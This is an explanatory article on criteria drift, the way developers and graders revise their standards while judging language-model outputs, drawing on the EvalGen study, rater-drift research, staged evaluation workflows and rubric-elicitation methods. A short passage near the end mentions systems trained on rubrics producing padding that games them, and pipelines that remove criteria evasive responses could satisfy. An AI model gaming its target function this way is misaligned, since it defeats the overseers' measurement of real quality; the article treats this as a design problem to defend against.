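# Criteria drift: how people change their evaluation standards while grading AI outputs

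## What are evaluation criteria, and why might they change during grading?

Criteria drift is a change in a person's standards for judging AI outputs, caused by the judging itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching software developers write and apply rules for grading a language model's work. The model had to list the well-known people, companies and other entities mentioned in each tweet. Two of the developers required every entity to be a proper noun, and at first they marked down any answer that broke this rule. After reading more answers, which varied a good deal in this respect, both wanted to loosen the rule so that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns.

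Another rule barred hashtags. Some answers copied a hashtag from the tweet, while others kept only the name, such as "Nike" for "#Nike". One developer didn't wonder whether the second kind was acceptable until such answers appeared on the screen. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said.

An output is anything the AI system produces that a person or program then grades, such as a summary, a research idea, or a code patch. A criterion is one stated requirement for a good output, such as "every extracted entity is a proper noun". A rubric is a set of criteria with rules for scoring them. For example, it might give two points for accuracy and one for brevity, or fail any output that doesn't meet every criterion. A grade is a person's verdict on one output, either overall or on one criterion.

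Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, too many to grade by hand, so they use programs to apply their criteria. Ordinary code can check some criteria, such as word count, more accurately than a person can. Qualities such as conciseness are hard to put into code, so developers prompt a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade the outputs. Developers also need to check the judge's grades, because small changes in the wording of its prompt can alter them.

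A score of this kind may only inform whoever reads it. It becomes a target function, the scoring rule that a system is optimised to do well on, once someone uses it to decide which version of the system to keep. Some tools already do this on a small scale by automatically trying variations of a prompt and looking for the one that scores highest on a metric the user has defined. In a self-improvement run, an AI system repeatedly changes itself or its successor and keeps the changes that raise its score on the target function. Freezing means fixing the target function so that it cannot change during a run, or during a stated part of one. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) gives a modest real example. Researchers tuned a generator of research ideas to one fixed snapshot of human ratings, then later checked whether the gains held up once people's standards had changed.

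### Tasks with no pass-or-fail check

For some tasks, a target function seems to need very little human judgement. Suppose a programmer wants a patch that fixes a bug. The programmer runs a suite of tests, which the patch passes or fails. The result will be the same tomorrow, no matter how many other patches the programmer reads. Somebody still had to use judgement to decide what the tests should check, and a patch can pass them all and still be clumsy or hard to maintain.

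Shankar and colleagues compare the checks that developers write for language models with software tests of this sort. The comparison works well enough for things like format and length, but not for much of what people care about. In another of their tasks, a model wrote product descriptions from Amazon listings and customer reviews, and the descriptions were not supposed to say anything bad about the product. A fully automated tool proposed, among other checks, a Python function that looked for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". A description can be negative without using either phrase, so somebody has to read it to decide whether it meets the criterion.

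Professional work also often lacks a fully verifiable right answer. Parchami, Sala and Varma (2026) list healthcare, law, finance and research planning among the areas where evaluators use rubrics with LLM judges for this reason. In these areas the standard has to come from a person's judgement, and the rubric records that judgement so that a program can apply it repeatedly.

Evaluation criteria are hard to write down completely. Well before LLM judges, companies building machine learning systems paid crowdworkers to sort examples into categories, and had to explain those categories in written guidelines. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observed that complete guidelines are often prohibitive to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that gaps in them lead workers to interpret the same concept differently. Screening out careless workers does not help, because a careful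 worker can still read an incomplete guideline in a way its author did not intend.

### The circular problem

In the common-sense view of grading, graders first learn a set of stable standards and then apply them consistently. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, a study of how people score written exams, describes this view as ideal and over-simplified. Anyone who fixes a target function before a run relies on some version of it, because the standards have to be complete before the outputs arrive.

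Shankar and colleagues found that the developers they studied faced a catch-22. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't write useful criteria until they know how outputs go wrong and which faults matter. They learn this by grading. Developers who write the criteria first will leave out faults they have not yet seen. If they grade first, they will give some grades on grounds they later abandon, so their early and late grades will reflect different standards even though the labels are the same.

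In practice people draft criteria, grade a batch, revise the criteria and go back over the old grades, often several times. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme to cover errors that keep turning up in a pile of assignments. This process may never end. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs, and they doubt that more grading time would have settled the matter. That is a strong conclusion to draw from sessions in which each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool. It also leaves open why the criteria change. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are partly reacting to the peculiarities of the outputs in front of them.

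Grading outputs can change people's criteria, so the point at which they freeze those criteria matters for a self-improvement run. If they freeze them before grading any outputs, the system will spend the whole run optimising against a first draft.

### Where the names come from

Ten years earlier, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had described the problem among people who label data for machine learning. Their paper, *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, introduced the term concept evolution for changes in a labeller's idea of a category, such as spam email or travel-related web pages. Inconsistent labels harm the system that learns from them, so the researchers designed a labelling interface to reduce that harm.

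*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about gardening. They label the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then later decide that these pages do not belong. The labels they have already given those pages are now wrong under the new criterion, and standard machine learning cannot allow for this because it assumes that the labels define a fixed concept. The paper also describes a similar cycle in companies. A project owner writes guidelines, sends perhaps 50,000 examples out for labelling, finds from the results that the guidelines were wrong, and starts again. Going through the whole process of building and testing a model once typically takes weeks.

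In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label both times for 81.7% of pages on average. Carelessness could explain some of the disagreement, but random slips should roughly cancel out, and for six of the nine experts a test of symmetry found that labels had moved significantly more in one direction than in the other. Those six probably changed their labels for a more systematic reason, although the test cannot show whether they had rethought the concept or had simply become stricter or looser about it.

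The idea then spread to looser kinds of sorting. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini, 2018) likened concept evolution to the way analysts start on a large collection of documents with only a rough notion of the categories and work them out as they read. Shankar and colleagues introduced criteria drift in April 2024. The developers they studied were judging the quality of outputs, whereas the labellers of 2014 had been sorting items into categories. The outputs also came from a model that someone could swap or re-prompt at any time, which would produce new faults and perhaps new criteria.

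Neither "concept evolution" nor "criteria drift" is an ideal name. "Evolution" suggests improvement and "drift" suggests aimless movement, but it is often unclear which is happening. "Concept evolution" is also used in research on data streams, where it means that new classes appear in the incoming data, which can happen without anyone changing their mind (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*).

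### Other kinds of drift

"Drift" is a crowded word in this area, and three of its other uses are easy to confuse with criteria drift.

Concept drift, a standard term in machine learning, is a change in the data that a system receives. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a stream of inputs X with labels y. At each time t, the pairs come from a probability distribution p_t(X, y), and concept drift occurs when that distribution changes. If only the distribution of inputs, p(X), changes and the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the drift is "virtual". *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data and then given winter data. If p(y|X) changes, so that the same input now needs a different label, the drift is "real".

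Criteria drift fits the definition of real drift if X is an output and y is the grade a person gives it, so the formula alone can't distinguish the two. Papers don't always distinguish them either. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates real drift with a reader whose interests in news articles change. Concept drift usually comes from changes in the world outside a system, whereas criteria drift comes from the act of grading and can happen in a single afternoon with a fixed batch of a hundred outputs.

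A revised definition also needs a different remedy from a change in the weather. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes relabelling old items automatically where a program can apply the new rule, and asking people only about the ambiguous ones. If the developers had recorded which entities were proper nouns, a program could have regraded every old answer when the criterion changed from "all" to "most". This wouldn't work for a criterion that depends on expert judgement.

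The LLM judge can change as well. It is usually a commercial model hosted by a supplier, who may update it without notice. When a product's average score falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these cases with an anchor set, which is a fixed, held-out set of human-graded items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the items and human grades stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini model with another, the method traced the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that editing the judge's prompt can also shift conclusions.

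Li's method relies on the human grades staying fixed, so it cannot detect criteria drift. If the people who graded the anchor set have since changed their minds, the gap between the judge's grades and theirs does not change, and the monitor keeps comparing the judge with a standard they no longer hold.

Criteria drift most closely resembles rater drift in educational testing. Most discussions of rater drift concern severity. Examiners who mark essays for hours or days may become stricter or more lenient, and testing organisations check for this by having old answers scored again. However, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that a naive comparison can make examiners look stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on how the old answers were chosen.

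*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) represents an examiner's severity in each session as a number, β. The chance that the examiner awards a given score depends on θ − β, where θ is the candidate's ability, and on how hard it is to reach each successive score. β changes gradually, with each session's value centred on the previous one. An increase in β lowers every candidate's expected score from that examiner but does not change their order. The same is true of a leniency shift in someone who grades AI outputs, where they become more or less generous but keep the same criteria and relative weights. Criteria drift can change the order. For example, a developer who decides that "Nike" is an acceptable answer to "#Nike" may then prefer an output they had ranked below another.

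Pass-or-fail grades can hide whether graders changed a criterion or became more generous. When the two developers changed a criterion from "all" to "most", more outputs passed, and someone who saw only the grades might conclude that the developers had become generous. Distinguishing between these explanations requires either the graders' reasons or separate grades for each criterion.

Some definitions of rater drift cover more than changes in severity. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) include changes in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. A developer who reinterprets their own rule about hashtags is doing something very similar. But an examiner works to established criteria that belong to the testing organisation, which treats departures as errors and uses calibration exercises to control them.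 The developers were grading against their own criteria, and no one else held a correct version they could return to.

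## What happened when developers wrote criteria and graded outputs together?

Shankar and colleagues found the evidence for criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Each check is either ordinary code or a prompt for an LLM judge, and it returns pass or fail for one output. The developer grades some outputs, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

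### How EvalGen works

The tool is an add-on to ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts on language models. A developer brings a prompt and a batch of outputs, then lets GPT-4 suggest criteria, writes them by hand, or grades at least five outputs before choosing criteria.

GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt. Each is a requirement in plain English that an output either meets or doesn't. The developer can reword, delete or add criteria, and decides whether code or an LLM judge should test each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for every criterion, since some of its code won't run and some will test the wrong thing. As soon as a candidate is ready, EvalGen runs it on all the outputs and discards it if it crashes.

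This takes a while, and the developer grades outputs in the meantime. The screen shows one output at a time, next to the prompt and the input, and the developer gives it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the version of the paper published in October 2024, Shankar and colleagues add that developers could write what was wrong with a bad output.

Each grade applies to the whole output. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate check that fails an output the developer liked moves down the ranking. A thumbs-down is less informative because it doesn't identify which criterion the output broke. The researchers chose a single grade to save developers time, but four of the nine people who later tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

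Few developers will grade a whole batch, so it matters which outputs they see. EvalGen estimates how likely each output is to be bad from the checks it fails. Failing a check that most outputs pass is stronger evidence than failing one that almost everything fails. The score σ for an output e therefore adds up the pass rates, or "selectivity", of the checks f that it fails:

σ(e) = Σ selectivity(f) × (1 − f(e))

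Here f(e) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Failing a check with a 95% pass rate adds 0.95 to an output's score, while failing one with a 10% pass rate adds only 0.10. (The preprint prints f(e) instead of 1 − f(e), which would add up the checks an output passes and contradict the explanation beside it.) EvalGen alternates between outputs with high and low scores so that the developer sees both good and bad ones. The researchers compared this with three other ways of choosing 16 outputs to grade, running each ten times. Random choice gave much more erratic results than the score-based methods, although alternating was not consistently the best of those.

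When the developer stops grading, EvalGen selects the candidate check for each criterion that agrees best with the grades, provided that it doesn't fail too many outputs the developer liked. A "report card" then shows how well each check, and the set as a whole, agrees with the grades. The developer can also run the checks on the full batch and see the results for ungraded outputs.

### Coverage, false failures and alignment

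The report card uses two measures from an earlier tool, SPADE (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024). Both apply to a set of checks, which fails an output if at least one check fails it. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the set fails, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that it fails. The developer's grades determine which outputs count as good or bad.

Coverage(F) = bad outputs that F fails ÷ all bad outputs

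FFR(F) = good outputs that F fails ÷ all good outputs

An output fails if it fails any one check, so adding a check to a set can never lower the set's coverage (the share of bad outputs it fails) or its false failure rate (FFR, the share of good outputs it fails). Developers who add checks to catch more faults will usually reject more good outputs too. A set that failed every output would have 100% coverage and an FFR of 100%.

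EvalGen combines the two into one figure, alignment, which is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the FFR:

Alignment(F) = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) ÷ (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so a set of checks needs to do reasonably well on both to score well. In one of the researchers' tests, EvalGen's checks had a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39. The formula gives 2 × 0.73 × (1 − 0.39) ÷ 1.34, or 66.46%, which matches the figure they report. It also reproduces their other alignment figures.

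This definition is in Appendix A.3 of the April 2024 preprint. The preprint's main text instead describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the FFR itself, which would give about 51% in the same example and would give checks a higher score for failing good outputs. Shankar and colleagues give the right formula in the main text of the published version, but they also equate alignment with the F1 score, a standard machine learning measure that is slightly different. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of failed outputs that are bad, and would be about 69% here.

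### The comparison with SPADE

Before bringing in any users, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, which produces checks without asking anyone to approve the criteria. SPADE gets its criteria from the history of edits to a prompt. Developers who notice a fault in the outputs usually add an instruction to prevent it, and each such instruction is a possible criterion. The edit history is therefore a partial record of someone working out criteria by reading outputs. In the SPADE paper, Shankar and colleagues give the example of seven versions of a prompt for recommending films. The third asks for a concise note, the fourth limits the note to 100 words, and the seventh forbids any mention of the user's race or ethnicity.

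GPT-4 turns each edit into candidate checks. A vague criterion such as conciseness may produce several, for instance a limit on sentences, a limit on words, and a question for an LLM judge. A handful of edits can produce more than 50 candidates, many of them redundant or wrong. In an early release of the tool, GPT-4 implemented the criterion "avoid unrelated ideas" with code that searched for phrases such as "unrelated". SPADE then looks for the smallest set of checks that reaches a minimum coverage and stays below a maximum FFR. It treats this as an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The main variables here are 1 for each check it keeps and 0 for each it drops.

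The researchers ran both tools on two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract six kinds of information, such as symptoms and new medications, from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations, without including anything that identified the patient. The product task used the Amazon listings and had 100 outputs. Two of the researchers graded every output and judged 57 of the medical outputs and 51 of the product descriptions to be good.

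The researchers gave SPADE all of these grades but gave EvalGen only 16 per task, because they thought it unrealistic to expect a user to grade many more in one session. However, they also gave EvalGen criteria that they had chosen. The medical outputs had to keep to a word limit, include all six items and contain no personal information. The product descriptions had to stay positive, contain no links, use Markdown formatting and keep to a word limit.

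| Task and tool | Outputs | Bad outputs | Checks selected | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 84 | 27 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical, SPADE | 84 | 27 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Product, EvalGen | 100 | 49 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Product, SPADE | 100 | 49 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

EvalGen did clearly better than SPADE on the product task. Its four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, compared with 24 for SPADE's nine checks, and both sets wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical task, EvalGen only matched SPADE's result, but used fewer checks. It left out a check for neutral tone, which the researchers considered unnecessary.

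Neither tool did well in absolute terms. Both missed 18 of the 27 bad medical outputs, in a task where leaked personal information was a common fault. Their alignment of 48% is slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each output, since a coin toss has a coverage and an FFR of one half. The medical checks were still more informative than a coin because they failed bad outputs three times as often as good ones, a difference that is visible in coverage and FFR but not in the alignment figure alone. On the product task, SPADE couldn't find a workable set until the researchers raised the permitted FFR from 10% to 40%. Using either set of product checks as a target function would penalise a system for roughly two in five of the descriptions that the graders liked.

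It is hard to say how much of EvalGen's advantage came from human criteria. The tools also select checks by different methods, and the criteria came from the team that had graded the outputs, so whoever chose them may already have known what tended to go wrong. In the published version, Shankar and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, meant to ensure that any problems in the user study would not come from a badly built tool.

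### The nine developers

The researchers recruited participants for the user study on Twitter, asking for people interested in the problem of "who validates the validators". They took the first nine who could code and had built something with language models for a company or product. The group included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. People who answer a post like that have probably thought about evaluation already, and may be more willing than most to question their own criteria.

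Shankar and colleagues defend their sample of nine volunteers by citing usability research in which as few as five participants gave significant insights. That standard is fair for finding interface problems. A few clear cases are also enough to establish that criteria drift happens, but nine people are too few to measure how common it is.

The developers worked over Zoom for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud, and then answered questions for about ten minutes. They were asked to build a set of checks for a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Three people changed the prompt, and one of them switched to classifying the tweets' sentiment. Almost all of the study's evidence on criteria drift therefore comes from one task with very short outputs. Longer outputs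 give a reader more to judge, so the task may understate the problem.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was also weaker than GPT-4, which wrote the checks, and is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model would make different mistakes and might lead people to change their criteria in different ways.

Six of the developers began by asking for suggested criteria, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. The other two, P4 and P9, graded between five and ten outputs before asking for suggestions. Typically, people deleted some of the suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted, and P4 said they helped with writer's block. GPT-4 therefore wrote the first version of most criteria. Some people may have made later changes because they noticed that a criterion they had accepted did not quite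 say what they meant, which is a smaller change than revising their standards.

P9 chose to grade first because it seemed to require the least thought, but after finding rules that weren't in the prompt, decided it was the right way to start. P2 started with criteria and regretted it, saying "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

### New criteria and new readings of old ones

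The researchers saw criteria change in two ways. People wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behavior. Five people (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9) did both. P9 did so despite grading first, though P4, who also graded first, is not among the five.

The interface made it hard to add criteria while grading. A developer who thought of a new one had to wait until EvalGen had finished testing all the candidate checks, go past the report card, and start the whole process again. They could give the output a thumbs-down, but EvalGen would use that grade to choose between checks for the existing criteria, none of which covered the fault. The study is therefore better evidence of what people wanted to change than of what their criteria would have become. Developers may also have thought of new criteria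 but not mentioned them because they had nowhere to enter them.

Reinterpreting a criterion was a subtler change. Two developers, P2 and P8, wanted to relax "all the entities are proper nouns" to "most". Because the prompt allowed at most three entities, an answer with two proper nouns out of three would then pass.

One such change can noticeably alter the report card. Suppose a developer has graded eight outputs good and eight bad, and the checks fail six of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Alignment is 86%. If the developer then decides that one of the six was acceptable, coverage falls to five out of seven, the FFR rises to one in nine, and alignment drops to 79%, even though the checks and outputs haven't changed.

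Several people went back and changed earlier grades, which the tool allowed. Twice, P8 instead gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues remark that this may be good labelling practice but is bad for alignment. It also hides criteria drift from anyone who looks only at the grades, because the grades look consistent even though the grader no longer agrees with them. EvalGen would then select checks that matched an opinion P8 no longer held.

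One developer, P7, had to rethink the rule about hashtags after seeing answers that gave "Nike" for "#Nike", and another, P5, was unsure about the same thing. Shankar and colleagues describe P7's case as an example of criteria drift but leave P7 out of their lists of people whose criteria changed. Perhaps the count should be six, or perhaps they thought P7 was only clarifying a rule that had been vague from the start. It is difficult to distinguish changing a rule from clarifying it when the main evidence is think-aloud remarks.

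P5 and P9 both had a criterion against hashtags, and EvalGen gave them the same code, which looked for the # character. This matched P9's grades, because P9 was happy to have "Nike" in the answer as long as the # sign was gone. It did not match the grades of P5, who eventually decided that a brand mentioned only in a hashtag should not appear in the answer at all. More grading would not have helped P5, because EvalGen could only choose from candidates GPT-4 had written, and they all used the same interpretation of the criterion. P5 needed to rewrite the criterion, but had to grade several outputs before knowing how to word it.

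In another disagreement, two developers differed over whether "Nike" was a better answer than "Nike Shoes". This was a difference in taste, and neither had written the preference down as a criterion.

### Did the checks match the grades?

At the end, each developer rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers called the checks "assertions."

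| Developer | Graded before choosing criteria | Added and reinterpreted criteria | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | No | No | 6 |
| P2 | No | Yes | 5 |
| P3 | No | No | 3 |
| P4 | Yes | No | 4 |
| P5 | No | Yes | 5 |
| P6 | No | Yes | 3 |
| P7 | No | No | 1 |
| P8 | No | Yes | 2 |
| P9 | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The median confidence rating is 4, the middle of the scale, and the ratings are spread over most of it. In the preprint, Shankar and colleagues wrote that people had low confidence mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria, but the published version omits this explanation. The ratings offer little support for it. The five people whose criteria changed in both ways gave an average rating of 4.0 and the other four gave 3.5, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people.

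Some participants were dissatisfied for other reasons. Four were puzzled that their grades seemed to have no effect on some checks written in code, as happened to P5 with the hashtags. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single grade. P3 wanted to set a separate limit on false failures for each criterion, because only some faults are tolerable.

Five people also distrusted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a program can measure more reliably than a person. When a check and a grade disagree on those criteria, the grader may well be wrong, and choosing the check that best fits the grades would make the evaluation worse.

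Three of the nine developers restarted EvalGen to revise their criteria, and more than half said they would have liked more time to continue. P9 wondered how to maintain a set of checks over the long term, and whether that would mean repeating the entire process. No one completed enough rounds to show whether changes to the criteria would have become smaller.

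## Do experts, lay people and language models revise their criteria in the same way?

The nine developers in the EvalGen study wrote criteria and graded outputs in a single sitting. Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues separated the two steps and compared different kinds of evaluator in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (presented at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, in April 2026). They recruited five dietitians, five specialists in teaching mathematics, and ten lay people who had sought expert help in one of those fields. They also gave the same tasks to five language models, in the versions available in August 2024.

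Each field had three scenarios. In nutrition, a person trying to manage their blood sugar asks whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal is a good choice, a woman with Crohn's disease asks what to eat and what to avoid, and a man who weighs 230 pounds asks which diets might help him lose weight. In mathematics, one student wants a hint for solving an equation but not the answer, another wants feedback on a wrong solution to a problem about two cars, and a third asks when and why to use the quadratic formula. Participants first read only the prompt and wrote criteria (the a priori phase). They then read three outputs for the scenario and refined their criteria or added new ones (the a posteriori phase).

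### Criteria written from the prompt alone

Experts wrote the most detailed criteria. They tended to work out how they would answer a client or student, then turn that answer into a checklist. One dietitian wanted the model to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. Dietitians also wanted the model to ask questions, such as how much weight the man hoped to lose and by when.

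Lay people cared more about how easy an answer was to read and use. They asked for short answers, bulleted lists, and comparisons of breakfast prices.

The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. For example, the person asking about cereal wanted to know about possible substitutes, and GPT-4o wrote that the explanation should include possible substitutes. Staying close to the prompt had one advantage in an earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-4o as the only model. Only GPT-4o's criteria required explanations to suit the student's level, although the prompts had also told the experts and lay people what that level was.

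### What changed after people saw outputs

The totals below add up the average number of criteria that each person or model set on every theme, across all three scenarios.

| Group | A priori | A posteriori | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 | +14% |
| Lay people, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 | −27% |
| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 | −14% |
| Mathematics experts | 14.4 | 17.4 | +21% |
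| Lay people, mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 | +7% |
| Models, mathematics | 25.8 | 17.6 | −32% |

Both groups of experts set somewhat more criteria after seeing outputs, and the models set fewer. The subjects of the criteria changed more than most of these totals suggest. Before seeing any outputs, dietitians set no criteria about whether an output was understandable; afterwards, they set an average of 4.2 each. Their criteria about personalising the advice fell from 2.2 to 1.0. In the earlier version, which gives a finer breakdown, criteria requiring the model to ask the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

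These averages don't show what happened to individual criteria. A dietitian who had already asked for personalised advice may have seen no reason to write it down again, so the lower count doesn't prove that anyone stopped wanting it. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that seeing concrete outputs narrowed people's attention and made some criteria feel more relevant than others. The groups were also so small that one dietitian who wrote five extra criteria would raise the group's average by a point.

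Experts often added a criterion because an output had got something wrong or left something out. When an output didn't mention allergens, one expert added a criterion that outputs should mention them. Another saw advice to "limit" a nutrient and decided such advice should come with evidence-based guidance. Mathematics experts added criteria about giving hints, probably because the model kept giving full answers to a student who had asked for a hint.

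Other new criteria described things the outputs already did. Some outputs used bullet points and headings, and experts who had not mentioned layout before began to ask for it. Some lay people added a criterion about staying hydrated after reading that advice in an output, and so did GPT-4o. After reading an explanation of the quadratic formula, GPT-4o also added a requirement to distinguish real from complex solutions.

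Copying a feature from an output can produce a useful criterion. The lay people who copied hydration chose something experts already thought relevant, since dietitians had set an average of 0.6 criteria on it before they saw any outputs. But a lay person may be unable to tell good advice like this from a plausible error.

The researchers concluded that experts revised their criteria in response to errors and lay people in response to gaps, while the models responded to neither. If a model uses whatever it reads as a guide to what a good answer contains, it can turn an output's mistakes into requirements.

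### Convergence, drift and overfitting

The three groups' criteria became more alike in the second phase. Lay people had asked for clear layout from the start, and experts began asking for it after seeing outputs that had it. Lay people's and GPT-4o's criteria on hydration became closer to the dietitians'. However, GPT-4o still set no formatting criteria for the mathematics tasks.

The most likely reason for the convergence is that everyone had read the same three outputs. Szymanski and colleagues explain it as belief updating, in which people who receive the same evidence shift their views in similar directions. Agreement between graders may therefore not be a sign that a criterion is sound. If all three outputs had used tables instead of bullet points, the experts might have agreed just as readily on tables.

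Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change they saw was genuine criteria drift and how much was overfitting, where people and models fit their criteria so closely to the outputs shown that the criteria work badly on new ones. The two can overlap, because criteria can also drift for the worse. It would be more useful to know whether the revised criteria also suit other outputs. Researchers could find out by showing the same people three new outputs, preferably from a different model, and asking which of their new criteria they would keep. Szymanski and colleagues didn't do this, and they didn't test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores.

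The design also makes it hard to tell how much the outputs influenced the changes in criteria. Participants had instructions to refine or add criteria, which almost guarantees some change. The prompt for the models was even blunter, with instructions to "either refine the initial criteria or create new evaluation criteria" and no option to leave the list unchanged.

More importantly, no comparison group took a second look at the prompt without seeing any outputs. People often think of more requirements when they return to a task, so some of the new criteria could have come from rereading the question. The person asking about cereal had already mentioned allergens and said that breakfast needed to be quick and easy, yet an expert added the allergen criterion described above only in the second phase, and GPT-4o added its criterion about quick preparation then too. The criteria about bullet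 points and hydration are harder to explain by rereading because the prompts mention neither, though more thought might have produced those as well. Everyone also did the two phases in the same order, so tiredness may account for some of the falls.

### Do models do better with good and bad examples?

A later experiment with language models comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria in separate runs, so no model had an earlier list to revise or was told to revise one. In one condition, the model saw only a description of the task. In another, it also saw sample inputs, such as a news article to summarise. In the third, each sample input came with one output that people had rated highly and one that they had rated poorly.

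The tasks came from four existing datasets of conversations, summaries and answers to instructions, each with its own human criteria. The researchers measured how many of a model's distinct criteria matched a human criterion.

| Model | Task only | With inputs | With good and bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Llama | 73% | 75% | 94% |
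| Mixtral | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen | 67% | 77% | 65% |

Showing the models good and bad outputs did not bring every model's criteria closer to the human ones. Llama's moved much closer, but GPT-4o's moved further away. Averaged over the five models, the match was 78% without examples and 77% with good and bad outputs. Each figure rests on only about 13 to 23 distinct criteria, so two or three of them can shift it by ten points or more. The measure also counts a sensible criterion as a mismatch if the human list doesn't include it.

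The researchers did not tell the models to look for faults in either experiment, but newer methods do. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares pairs of outputs during training and adds criteria as new errors appear. Some of the new criteria require evidence or practical feasibility. Others are meant to prevent gaming, such as the criterion that a response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". A person writing a rubric might not think to forbid this padding until a system trained on the rubric started to produce it.

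*Rubricon* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches for such cases. A model drafts five rubrics, and the pipeline keeps the one whose criteria best separate strong responses from weak ones. It then generates responses designed to satisfy that rubric, identifies what is still wrong with them, and turns each defect into a new criterion. It also removes criteria that a weak or evasive response could meet. The pipeline deliberately produces the kind of unexpected faults that developers in the EvalGen study found by chance while grading.

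Some evidence suggests that rubrics revised by models can come closer to human standards. *SkillCoach* (2026) compares first and revised versions of rubrics for grading the steps an AI agent takes during a task. On 50 test cases from ten kinds of task set aside for testing, coverage of the points in a human reference rose from 71.56 to 83.70 out of 100. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the coverage, so people would still need to check whether its judgments match their own.

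The 2024 finding that models don't respond to errors therefore looks specific to those models and that prompt. But when a model adds a criterion, somebody still has to decide whether it is wanted. The EvalGen developers didn't need this extra step when they relaxed their rule about proper nouns, because they were reporting what they now wanted.

### How teachers revise rubrics

Teachers grade far more answers than the participants in any of these studies, and they revise their criteria as they go. Shankar and colleagues cite *Gradescope* (2017) for this. It describes an online platform for grading scanned homework and exams, whose main innovation is a "dynamically evolving rubric" for each question. By 2017, instructors at 200 institutions had used the platform to grade more than 10 million pages. That is good evidence that instructors find an editable rubric useful, but the paper's abstract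 doesn't report how often or why they change one.

The University of Dayton's *Simplify with Gradescope* gives an example of such a change from an economics exam. An instructor takes off a point whenever a student misidentifies the consumer's utility function, then decides not to penalize that mistake. Changing the deduction to zero corrects every exam graded so far, but only because the instructor has already marked which exams contain the mistake. Someone would have to reread the earlier exams to check for a new kind of mistake.

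Not everyone wants rubrics to change during grading. Chapman University's *New Gradescope Feature* (April 2025) describes a new option that lets instructors lock a rubric so that nobody can edit it. Gradescope's own guide, *How can I edit the rubric for this assignment*, describes a less strict setting that lets instructors edit the rubric but allows teaching assistants only to apply it. When several people grade the same exam, this keeps one assistant's change of mind from altering everyone else's standard.

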